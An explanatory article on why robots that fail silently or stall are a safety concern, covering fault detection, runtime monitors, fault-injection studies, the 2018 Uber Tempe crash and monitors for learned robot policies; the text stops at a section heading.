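# Why robots that fail silently or stall are a safety concern

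## What it means for a robot to fail silently or to stall

A crashed desktop program can wait until somebody restarts it, but a robot that stops may be blocking a traffic lane or holding a load in the air. A surgical robot that stops mid-operation may have an instrument inside a patient.

Robots can fail in two ways that look harmless from outside. In a *silent failure*, something goes wrong, but the robot carries on and neither its software nor the people overseeing it detect the problem. In a *stall*, the robot stops and stays stopped when it should act or move out of the way. Many remedies for silent failure make the robot stop more readily, so they tend to cause stalls.

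### The robots now at work among the public

Factories still buy most of the robots sold to businesses. The International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) counts more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025 and almost 250,000 "professional service robots", which work for businesses outside manufacturing. Transport and logistics accounted for 117,000 of the service robots. These machines move about, often among people who have had no training with them.

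The best-documented fleet on the streets belongs to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. It had 4,000 cars in October 2026 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026) and operated in 15 US cities (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). Unnamed people familiar with the matter say Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo does not publish fleet sizes by city, but Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles (cited in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026).

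Ride counts are more reliable, at least in California, where the state regulator collects them. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 357,000 a week, according to regulator data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. For nearly half the miles, the cars had no passenger aboard to notice if they behaved oddly. For the whole country, secondhand reports such as UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* give a figure of more than half a million paid rides a week.

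The Chinese company Baidu runs a comparable service called Apollo Go. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) claims a "global footprint" of 30 cities, but not all of them have paying riders, since the cars are still being tested in London and Hong Kong. An earlier release by Baidu (2026) gives 3.2 million fully driverless rides for the first three months of the year, which, like the city count, is the company's own figure.

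Hospital fleets are much smaller. Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm that fetches and carries items for nurses, is among the most widespread. In January 2026, there were nearly 100 Moxi robots in over 25 hospital facilities, and they had made 1.25 million deliveries, according to Serve Robotics (2026), which was buying Moxi's maker at the time. Other hospital robots carry specimens and medicines, and PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes a new one that moves empty beds.

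Surgical robots are far more numerous. Intuitive had 12,094 da Vinci systems installed worldwide on 30 September 2026, 12% more than a year before (Intuitive, 2026). A surgeon steers the da Vinci's instruments from a console, so it is a robot in a weaker sense than a robotaxi. The surgeon makes the decisions, and the part that can fail silently is the machinery between the surgeon's hands and the patient.

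### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering is the branch of computing that studies how systems fail and how far people can justifiably trust them. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error.

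For example, a hospital delivery robot may work out its position partly by counting the turns of its wheels. If a screw on the counter works loose, that is a fault, but it stays dormant while the robot runs on a smooth floor. When the robot crosses a door sill, the counter shakes and skips, leaving the position in the robot's memory 40 centimetres off. This wrong position is an error. It has not yet caused a failure and may never cause one, because the corridor is wide and the next laser scan of the walls may correct the position. If no correction comes, the failure occurs when the robot turns 40 centimetres too early and drives into a door frame.

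A safeguard can act between an error and the failure it would cause. Avižienis and colleagues call an error *detected* if a message or signal indicates its presence, and *latent* if none does. A routine that compared the wheel count with the laser scan would turn the latent error into a detected one while the robot was still partway down the corridor.

The chain also continues beyond the robot, because one system's failure is an external fault for whatever depends on it. When a robot jams in a door frame, the medicine it was carrying does not reach the ward, and nobody can use the door.

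If failure is measured against what a system is for, a robot can follow its written specification exactly and still fail, because the specification is only somebody's attempt to describe that purpose. People may recognise such a failure only by its consequences. For example, a rule that makes a robotaxi ask for human advice at a dead traffic light is sensible when one light is broken, but much less sensible when a whole district loses power, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025 with Waymo's cars on the streets.

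### Silent failure and fail-silent design

The word "silent" causes trouble, because engineers use it for two things that are almost opposites.

A robot fails silently when it malfunctions without alerting anybody. For example, a robotaxi's front camera might freeze and keep sending its last picture, which shows an empty road. Each picture arrives on time and in the right format, so the car drives on towards whatever has since stepped into the road.

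A *fail-silent* component is designed to deliver either a correct output or none at all, which makes it a defence against silent failures. For example, a fail-silent camera would check its own pictures and switch itself off when they stopped changing the way live pictures do. A timer that expects thirty pictures a second could then easily detect the gap.

These terms vary in the engineering literature. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean that the system delivers nothing at all, and the frozen camera would be an "unsignaled failure". They also treat fail-silence as a matter of degree, so a system qualifies if its failures take that form "to an acceptable extent". This allowance matters in practice because no real camera detects every way its own pictures can go wrong.

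A fail-silent component can stall the whole robot even when it works as designed. If a car's only front camera switches itself off, the car can't see ahead and can do little except stop. A spare camera can prevent this, but it costs money and can have the same weaknesses as the original.

### Why nobody can list the situations in advance

Designers can't test a robot in every situation it might meet. Just 30 yes-or-no features of a street scene, such as rain, roadworks or a cyclist, give more than a billion combinations. A worse problem is that designers can't list features that nobody has thought of.

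Even the faults are hard to list completely. Avižienis and colleagues classify them from eight viewpoints, which would allow 256 combined classes, but identify only 31 of these as likely and add that others may turn up. They also count omissions in the description of a system's surroundings as faults. Most of the faults that remain in large software after testing are, they say, elusive, because they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside demands that engineers struggle to reproduce.

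Makers limit the situations a robot must handle by defining its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which they designed it to work. For a robotaxi, these include certain roads, weather and speeds. This rules out many situations, but the makers still can't list all those that remain. For example, a robotaxi travelling at 40 kilometres an hour on a dry, mapped street is well inside its domain, but it could still end up behind a lorry carrying traffic lights.

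Such a lorry is a particular problem for a *learned policy*, a controller trained from data to turn sensor readings into actions. Training on past experience is spreading in hospitals as well as on roads. Diligent Robotics (2026), the maker of Moxi, began rolling out a second generation of the robot in August with a model that learns from the experience of the company's fleet. A situation is *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the policy's training data. The lorry full of traffic lights is probably out-of-distribution, although it is inside the operational design domain. The makers chose and documented the limits of that domain, but nobody has mapped the limits of what the training data covers.

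Learned policies are prone to silent failure because they return an output for any input. Given an image unlike anything in its training data, a driving policy still produces a steering angle in the usual format, and nothing in the number shows that it is a guess. The hardware may be working perfectly, so a check for broken parts finds nothing wrong.

### Safe states

When a robot's software does detect a problem, the robot needs to reach a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without unacceptable risk. A *fail-safe* robot goes to a safe state when something in it fails, while a *fail-operational* robot keeps its essential functions running after the failure. Whether a robot needs to be fail-safe or fail-operational depends largely on how far away its safe state is.

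One switch can put a factory arm behind a fence in a safe state. The switch cuts the power, spring-loaded brakes lock the joints, and the arm can stay in that position for days.

A car in the middle lane of a motorway has no such switch. Without power its automated driver can no longer steer or sense anything, and the car rolls to a halt in front of traffic that is moving at 30 metres a second. Its safe state is on the hard shoulder or, better, off the motorway altogether. To get there it has to go on steering, braking and sensing for perhaps half a minute *after* something has failed, which is why it must be fail-operational for at least that long. (Engineers call the stable, stopped state at the end of this manoeuvre a minimal risk condition.)

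Cutting the power to a surgical robot leaves its instruments in place inside the patient. This may be tolerable for a moment, but the patient is under anaesthetic and may be bleeding. The situation is safe only once the staff have withdrawn the instruments and the surgeon can finish the operation by other means.

Avižienis and colleagues define *safety* as the absence of catastrophic consequences and *availability* as readiness for correct service, and note that the two can conflict. The conflict is tolerable with the factory arm, because stopping it hurts nobody and the plant only loses some output. But safety and availability are hard to separate when a car has stopped in front of an ambulance, because the car's failure to move is the danger. Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, with severity judged by the consequences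 for the system's surroundings. By that standard, a car that stops dead at any uncertainty in its software is not fail-safe on a busy road.

### Four outcomes

A *runtime monitor* is a program that tracks a robot while it works and raises an alarm when the robot seems to be failing. A robot with a monitor can end up in four situations besides the ordinary one, in which nothing is wrong and no alarm sounds.

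| Outcome | Real problem? | Alarm? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled problem | Yes | Yes | Reaches a safe state or continues safely |
| Harmful stop | Yes | Yes | Stops where stopping does harm |
| Missed problem | Yes | No | Carries on |
| Needless stop | No | Yes | Stops for no good reason |

Silent failures come from missed problems. Harmful stops and needless stops become stalls if the robot stays still while somebody needs it to move. Avižienis and colleagues say a detecting mechanism can itself fail in two ways, by leaving a failure unsignaled or by raising a false alarm. The first corresponds to the missed problem and the second to the needless stop. Better detection will not prevent a harmful stop, because the monitor detects the problem correctly and the robot then responds in the wrong way.

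Most monitors trade off missed problems against needless stops. A typical monitor computes a score *s* for how abnormal the robot's situation looks and raises an alarm when *s* exceeds a threshold *t*. The chance of a miss is the probability that *s* ≤ *t* when there is a real problem, and the chance of a false alarm is the probability that *s* > *t* when there is none. Some harmless scenes look strange and some dangerous ones look ordinary, so their scores overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

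Because real problems are rare, catching a few more of them can add many needless stops. Suppose a robot meets one real problem in 1,000 hours, and its monitor checks the score once a second, or 3.6 million times in all. At a cautious setting, the monitor catches 80% of real problems and gives one false alarm per million checks, which makes 3.6 needless stops for each real problem. At a more sensitive setting, it catches 95% but gives five false alarms per million checks, which makes 18 needless stops. Per 1,000 hours, the more sensitive setting catches 0.15 more problems and adds 14.4 needless stops, or 96 for each extra problem caught. That may be well worth it if the problem is a brake failure and the stops are short pauses in a side street, but not if each stop blocks a tram line.

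Real monitors are more sophisticated than this. Many wait for several high scores in a row before raising an alarm, which reduces false alarms but delays the warning. A monitor that separates the two sets of scores more widely can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, and so can richer sensor data. Diligent Robotics says it has taken this approach. Its chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, said at the launch of the new Moxi that the first generation "often had to move conservatively" to be safe in crowded hallways, and that better sensors, computing and models would let the robot move with more confidence. This is a sales claim, and the company gave no failure rates with it, but it fairly describes how a cautious setting limits a robot in daily work.

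With a large fleet, even a very low rate of needless stops means the city has to deal with them every day. If one in 10,000 of Waymo's rides in California in September had ended in a needless stop, there would have been about 36 such stops a week. If its rides grow fivefold along with the planned fleet, the rate would have to fall to one in 50,000 to keep the number of blocked lanes the same.

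## Detecting faults in the robot's own hardware and software

A robot's cameras can freeze, its computers can crash and its cables can work loose. The checks for such faults are much older than learned policies, and robot makers took most of them from aircraft, chemical plants and ordinary cars. Two standards that shape this work are IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics in any industry, and ISO 26262, which adapts it to road vehicles.

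Some hardware faults occur at random. For example, alpha particles and neutrons can corrupt a chip's memory until it is next written to, according to the chipmaker Infineon. No design eliminates such faults, so engineers also have to detect them. A software bug, by contrast, is present from the start and gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions return, so a safeguard that relies on a second copy of the same software can fail in the same way.

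### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A *watchdog timer* is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that counts down and restarts the computer when it reaches zero. Working software resets the counter before that happens, perhaps every 50 milliseconds. If the program crashes or gets stuck, whatever the cause, the resets stop and the computer restarts. But the resets only show that one part of the program is still running. A planner that keeps computing paths into a wall can still reset its watchdog on time. The restart can also create a hazard, because if a driving computer needs 20 seconds to start up, something else has to steer the car in the meantime.

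A *heartbeat* is a short message that a component sends at fixed intervals while it is running. The receiver raises an alarm after, say, three missed messages. Missing heartbeats can reveal a broken cable or a dead sensor, which a watchdog inside the main computer would miss. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses "silent failure" for a crash that stops all of a sensor's data. With a heartbeat check, this is one of the easier faults to detect.

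The camera that keeps sending its last picture is harder to detect. Suppose its image sensor has stopped, but the chip that packs pictures into messages still works. Thirty times a second, this chip takes the old picture from memory, adds the current time and the next serial number, and sends it. The messages arrive on schedule, so the heartbeat check passes. Checks on the times and serial numbers also pass, because the chip that writes them still works.

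### Plausibility checks

To catch the frozen camera, the robot has to examine the pictures themselves. A *plausibility check* compares a reading with what is physically possible or with other readings. Live pictures contain random noise, so two in a row are almost never identical in every pixel, even when the car is parked in front of a wall. An alarm after three identical pictures in a row would catch the freeze in about a tenth of a second. Other plausibility checks look for a speed reading that changes faster than is physically possible, or for wheel sensors that read zero while satellite positioning shows the car moving.

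These checks miss wrong readings that look reasonable. If a fault delays the pictures by half a second instead of freezing them, each one still differs from the last and looks normal. But at 50 km/h, the car is 7 metres past where it was when each picture was taken. Possenti and colleagues describe a similar fault in radar, where slow processing produces outdated lists of nearby objects.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes simulations in which an attacker feeds old but otherwise valid data from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, to Autoware, an open-source driving system. In the worst case, the car failed to detect an oncoming vehicle and hit it head-on at an intersection. The attacker chose the delays, so the simulations don't show how often an ordinary fault would cause such a crash.

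Slow drift is also hard to catch because no single change is big enough to look suspicious. Vibration and ageing gradually shift a sensor out of alignment, and Possenti and colleagues call this "particularly insidious" because the system keeps operating while its sensors' readings increasingly diverge. Comparing readings with another sensor's will reveal the drift once the gap exceeds a tolerance, but a tight tolerance also triggers alarms over potholes and temperature changes.

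### Comparing two channels and voting among three

Another way to detect errors is to do the same work twice. In *dual-core lockstep*, two identical processors run the same program on the same data, and a comparator checks that the results match. This catches almost any random error that affects only one processor. However, a mismatch does not show which result is wrong, so the pair can only withhold its output. This makes the pair fail-silent, and the robot stops unless something else takes over.

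With three channels, a voter can output the result that two share, or the middle of the three readings. If three speed sensors read 13.9, 13.8 and 0 m/s, the voter outputs 13.8 and the car keeps driving. The third channel adds little to detection, but it lets the robot continue after a fault. Voting is therefore one of the few safeguards against silent failure that doesn't tend to cause stalls.

Majority voting among three channels requires an extra processor or sensor. Once one channel has failed, comparing the other two can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong, so a robotaxi should head for a safe place to stop instead of staying in service. The voter can also break, and if two channels go wrong in the same way, it discards the correct result from the third.

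### How much time a check has

ISO 26262 sets a deadline for these checks, called the *fault tolerant time interval*, which is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) describes it as the time limit for safety mechanisms to detect the fault and react. Texas Instruments therefore ties the frequency of periodic checks to this interval in its safety guidance for one of its chips.

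Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and its front camera freezes just as a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead. With no safeguard, the car reaches the pedestrian in 1.8 seconds. If the car takes 200 milliseconds to detect the fault and start braking, it covers 2.8 metres in that time. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes *v*²/2*a* = 13.9²/12 = 16.1 metres. The car stops after 18.9 metres, about 6 metres short of the pedestrian.

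The car has to start braking within the first 0.64 of the 1.8 seconds, because it needs 16.1 of the 25 metres to stop and can travel only 8.9 metres before braking. A check that waited for 20 identical pictures before raising an alarm would take 0.67 seconds, and the car would still be moving slowly when it reached the pedestrian. Waiting longer reduces false alarms, each of which would make the car brake hard with traffic behind it, but the wait has to fit within the 0.64 seconds.

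In practice, the interval is less exact than this arithmetic. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* notes that engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. In the example, one engineer might choose the collision at 1.8 seconds and another the last useful moment to brake at 0.64 seconds. ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify the interval and divide it up, but gives "very little guidance" on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019).

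### Diagnostic coverage

No set of checks catches every fault. Following ISO 26262, Arteris' *Critical Safety Overview and Definitions* defines *diagnostic coverage* as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control.

Suppose each robotaxi has a backup brake controller that develops dangerous faults, meaning ones that would stop it from braking when needed, at a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour. That is about one fault in 114 years. With 90% coverage, the checks miss a tenth of these faults, so undetected ones appear at a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour. If a workshop fully tests the controller once a year, or every 8,760 hours, a fault that appears at a random time stays hidden for half of that on average. The average chance that the controller has an undetected dangerous fault is then about

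10⁻⁷ × 4,380 = 4.4 × 10⁻⁴,

or one in 2,300. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, one or two would be driving around at any given time with a dead backup.

Raising the coverage to 99% cuts this chance tenfold, to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. A full test every month, even with 90% coverage, would reduce it slightly further, to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, because hidden faults would last only 365 hours on average. An operator that can't improve its automatic checks can therefore compensate with more frequent workshop tests, though these take cars off the road.

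Better coverage adds few stops for real faults in this example. If the controllers ran all year, a fleet of 4,000 would have about 32 detected faults a year with 90% coverage and 35 with 99%. The more sensitive checks could easily add more than three false alarms a year.

Hidden faults are more of a problem when there is no driver. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes a *latent fault* as one that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not perceive within a set time. In an ordinary car, the driver may feel a soft brake pedal or hear grinding. In a robotaxi, such faults can be found only through automatic checks, workshop tests or passenger complaints.

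Coverage figures also depend on somebody's list of the ways a part can fail. A type of fault missing from the list doesn't lower the figure, so a part rated at 99% coverage may have lower coverage in use.

### Common-cause failure

The argument for redundancy assumes that channels fail independently. If each of two controllers has a 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ chance of being out of action and their faults are unrelated, the chance that both are out is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁷. If 5% of the faults instead come from something that disables both controllers, such as a shared power supply, the chance of losing both rises to at least 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, about a hundred times as high. Reducing the faults that affect only one controller then helps very little.

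Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. ISO 26262 has a procedure for finding such failures, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes as a search for single events or causes that could defeat the required independence. Arteris explains that in lockstep chips, the checking processor usually runs one or two clock ticks behind the main one, so that a power glitch is less likely to corrupt both calculations in the same way. The delay doesn't protect against a bug, since both processors run the same faulty program. Microchip notes that basic redundancy can't prevent design faults in general, because both copies behave in the same faulty way.

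Sensors with different designs are less likely to fail at the same time. A camera and a LiDAR share few parts or bugs, and fog or a cracked lens affects them differently. But they sense the same street, and some conditions disrupt both at once.

### What fault-injection tests have found

Engineers test these defences with *fault injection*, which means creating faults on purpose. One simple method, which *ROS Help Desk* (2025) uses with the robot software framework ROS 2, is to put a small program between a sensor and the rest of the robot. The program delays or withholds the sensor's messages, or replaces them with wrong values.

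In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected 16 types of camera fault and eight types of LiDAR fault into Baidu's Apollo driving software. They simulated 100 traffic scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times. They ran every scenario with and without the fault, and counted a violation only if the fault-free run had none. A search program adjusted each fault to find harmful versions, so the results do not show how often such faults cause problems in real use.

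Apollo coped much better with camera faults than with LiDAR faults. The camera faults caused between 0.2 and 34.2 violations per 100 scenarios on average, and the LiDAR faults between 51 and 95. Turning the camera slightly out of position caused only 0.6 violations, because the LiDAR could compensate, while doing the same to the LiDAR caused 95. Apollo therefore had much less redundancy than its two kinds of sensor would suggest. A LiDAR knocked out of position still sends complete data on schedule, so it would pass a heartbeat check.

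Strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the LiDAR at the same time, so neither sensor could make up for what the other had lost, and violations rose markedly. The researchers then tested some of the harmful cases on a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of road users. On average, they reproduced 60% of the cases with a partly covered lens and 92% of those with strong light.

Tian and colleagues count collisions, blocking another road user and failing to arrive as violations, so their totals mix dangerous driving with stalls. One camera fault, a shift in colour, caused both. When the colours shifted towards red, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped at the intersection, holding up traffic. A shift towards yellow made it mistake yellow lights for green and drive through.

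Timing faults can matter more in some manoeuvres than in others. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests in which the driving software ran on a real onboard computer connected to a simulated world. The tests discarded a share of the camera pictures, which arrived ten times a second, and measured how often the car completed its manoeuvre.

| Pictures lost | Following a vehicle | Sharp turn | Overtaking |
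|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.58% | 100.00% | 97.08% |
| 2% | 99.58% | 99.58% | 87.50% |
| 5% | 97.92% | 96.25% | 73.75% |
| 10% | 94.16% | 88.75% | 54.58% |

These numbers make it hard to choose a single heartbeat setting. If pictures go missing independently, then at a 10% loss rate, where nearly half of overtaking attempts fail, a check that waits for three missed pictures in a row would raise an alarm only about once every two minutes. A check that reacts to every missed picture would raise an alarm about every ten seconds at a 1% loss rate, which the car mostly handles well. It might work better to count losses over several seconds and forbid overtaking above a certain rate, so that the car could keep driving in its lane instead of stopping.

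Yuan and Kurdahi also describe experiments that flipped bits in the computer's calculations. Errors in the control software, which issues the steering and braking commands, did the most harm, and errors in perception generally did the least. That suggests using the strictest comparison in the last steps before commands reach the wheels.

Real chip errors may look different from the injected ones, though. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to simulate faults in the circuits of a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most neural networks. Only a minority of the resulting bit-flip errors were flips of a single bit. Tests that flip one bit at a time may therefore poorly estimate how often errors do harm. Yuan and Kurdahi's ranking could still hold, because a wrong steering command reaches the wheels whatever corrupted it.

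### When every component works

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when the equipment works but is not good enough for the situation. The checks described here can find a component that has stopped, sends impossible values or produces different output from its duplicate. They compare a component with its specification or with another component, so they can't reveal anything the specification left out.

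Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a lorry carrying traffic lights, and its learned policy mistakes the lights for working signals. The cameras are sending sharp, current pictures and the software is resetting its watchdog on time, so checks on either find no fault. The second processor runs the same policy on the same pictures and gets the same answer, as would a third, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the mistake.

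## Detecting situations the robot was not built or trained for

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and its driving software had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, but the car was still travelling at 63 km/h when it hit her.

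### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added LiDAR, radar, cameras and its own driving software. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian.

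| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
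| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed the object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions, and without them it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When the label stayed the same, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would keep travelling along that lane, but the woman was walking across the lanes towards the car's path. Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered people doing this.

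The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her that the pause had begun. When it ended, the car still could not avoid the crash within the software's braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The software planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

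The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone records show she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Volvo's emergency braking might also have done so, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 16 km/h in the other three.

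After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and to brake up to its limit even when a collision is unavoidable.

The changing labels were a sign of trouble, and a monitor that counted the changes could have alerted the operator or slowed the car more than a second before the software recognised the emergency. Whether that would have been practical depends on how often the labels of harmless objects changed.

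### Hazards without a fault

Watchdogs and duplicate processors would not have detected a problem with the Tempe car, because no component had malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind. The current edition (ISO, 2022) defines the *safety of the intended functionality* as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", which can be gaps in the specification or shortcomings in the equipment's performance. An earlier version (ISO, 2019) also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by people.

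Uber's software had both kinds of insufficiency. Its specification did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and its perception system performed too poorly to classify a person with a bicycle consistently. An operator watching her phone during a long, uneventful test drive is arguably also foreseeable misuse.

A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that exposes an insufficiency. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how a triggering condition combines with the driving situation to produce unintended behaviour. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The insufficiencies were probably present on many earlier trips without causing harm, much as a hardware fault can lie dormant.

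Engineers who apply the standard sort scenarios by whether they are already known and whether the system handles them safely. Scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe are the hardest to deal with, and engineers search for them mainly through testing. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to automate the search. A program generates layouts with features such as clutter or a narrow passage and tests navigation software on them in a simulator. If the software breaks a safety limit, the program flags the layout as unknown and unsafe, and engineers can replay it while they fix the problem.

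Such a search finds only the problems that its layouts can represent. Developers may also know about a hazard without building software to handle it. Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians who crossed outside crosswalks, but had not built software that could predict their paths. Robots will therefore encounter some unsafe situations on the street or in the hospital ward, where a runtime monitor has to detect them as they happen.

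### Comparing what the robot sees with its training data

Recent research on monitoring learned policies often uses robot arms that learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task, and a neural network, the policy, learns to produce similar movements from camera pictures. In a typical setup, the policy plans the next 16 movements, the robot carries out eight of them, and the policy plans again from new pictures. Many of these policies are *generative*, which means they draw each plan at random from a range of plausible ones, so the same picture can lead to different plans.

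An out-of-distribution monitor compares the robot's current observations with those from its training or from earlier successful runs. Before it plans, the robot's policy compresses its observations into lists of numbers called *embeddings*. Monitors usually compare these embeddings because comparing images pixel by pixel would flag every change in lighting. A simple score is the distance from the current embedding to the nearest cluster of embeddings from successful runs.

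*Random network distillation* is a more elaborate way to score novelty, using two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, so it turns each embedding into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The second is trained to reproduce those numbers, using only embeddings from successful runs. The novelty score is the distance between the two outputs, which is small when the robot sees something familiar and tends to be larger when it sees something new.

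Unfamiliar situations aren't always dangerous. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a test in which two simulated robots had to close boxes of different sizes from those in their training. The policy still succeeded in 41% of these runs, but three monitors that compared embeddings raised an alarm in every successful run.

A robot can also go wrong in a scene that looks familiar. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), an arm had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape. In some runs, the researchers first rotated the rope about its own axis, which changed how it would bend. The difference wasn't visible in the first pictures and appeared only after the arm had put one end of the rope down.

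### Checking whether successive plans agree

A failing policy may change its plans erratically, so some monitors compare each plan with the one before. If the policy plans 16 movements and carries out eight before planning again, the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. In normal operation, these two sets of movements should roughly agree.

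Comparing a single old plan with a single new one would cause false alarms, because a generative policy can reasonably go left around a cup in one plan and right in the next. Agia's method, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), samples a batch of plans each time and compares the two batches. If half the plans go left and half go right both times, the batches match and the statistical distance between them is small. If nearly all the old plans go left and the new ones scatter in every direction, the distance is large. STAC adds up the distances since the start of the run,

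η = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ,

and raises an alarm when the total η exceeds a threshold. Using a running total lets it pick up a slight jitter that persists throughout the run, even if no single comparison looks alarming.

However, the total also grows the longer a run takes. Römer and colleagues found that running totals detected failures late, mainly because failed runs lasted longer than successful ones.

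STAC also tends to miss policies that fail consistently. If a robot steadily moves a cup to the wrong place, or has stalled and keeps planning to stay still, each new plan is consistent with the last.

### Asking a vision-language model about progress

Agia's full monitor, Sentinel, adds a vision-language model to catch these consistent failures. Such a model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Sentinel gives the model a series of pictures from the run so far, a description of the task and an instruction to watch for failure. It also gives the model the elapsed time and time limit, since a slow robot and a stuck one can look alike. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with "ok" or "failure".

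In the box-closing test, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled every successful run a failure when given only a single picture. When given a series of pictures, it correctly labelled 91% of the successful runs as successes. Its answers took 14 seconds on average, which is too slow to stop an arm from knocking something over but may be fast enough for a robot that has stalled. These experiments are from 2024, so newer models may well be faster and more accurate.

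### How well Sentinel works

Sentinel runs STAC and the vision-language model in parallel, and either can trigger an alarm. Agia tested it on three simulated tasks and a real one. In the simulated tasks, one robot pushed a T-shaped block into position, two robots closed a box, and two robots covered an object. In the real task, a mobile robot with one arm pushed a chair under a table. Agia set STAC's threshold using 50 successful runs of each simulated task and ten of the real one. For the tests, Agia changed the objects' sizes or positions beyond anything in the training data.

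The table gives results for the box task, in runs where most failures were erratic, and for the real chair. The box times are averages for the runs with unfamiliar boxes.

| Task | Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms among successes | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | STAC | 99% | 6% | 14.7 s |
| Closing a box | GPT-4o | 77% | 9% | 21.0 s |
| Closing a box | Sentinel | 100% | 13% | 14.3 s |
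| Pushing a chair | STAC | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Pushing a chair | GPT-4o | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Pushing a chair | Sentinel | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

In the box task, adding GPT-4o to STAC caught hardly any more failures and roughly doubled the false alarms. It was much more useful when the robots failed while acting consistently. In simulated tests with mostly that kind of failure, STAC alone detected 44% of failures and Sentinel, which combines the two, detected 93%, while the false alarm rate rose by seven percentage points.

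The chair result is encouraging, but it comes from only ten failures and ten successes. A monitor that detects only 74% of failures on average would still catch all ten about once in 20 such tests.

Agia also notes that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and is not designed to predict them. That may be enough when a chair has started to turn sideways, but a robot carrying something fragile near a patient would need an earlier warning.

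### Conformal thresholds

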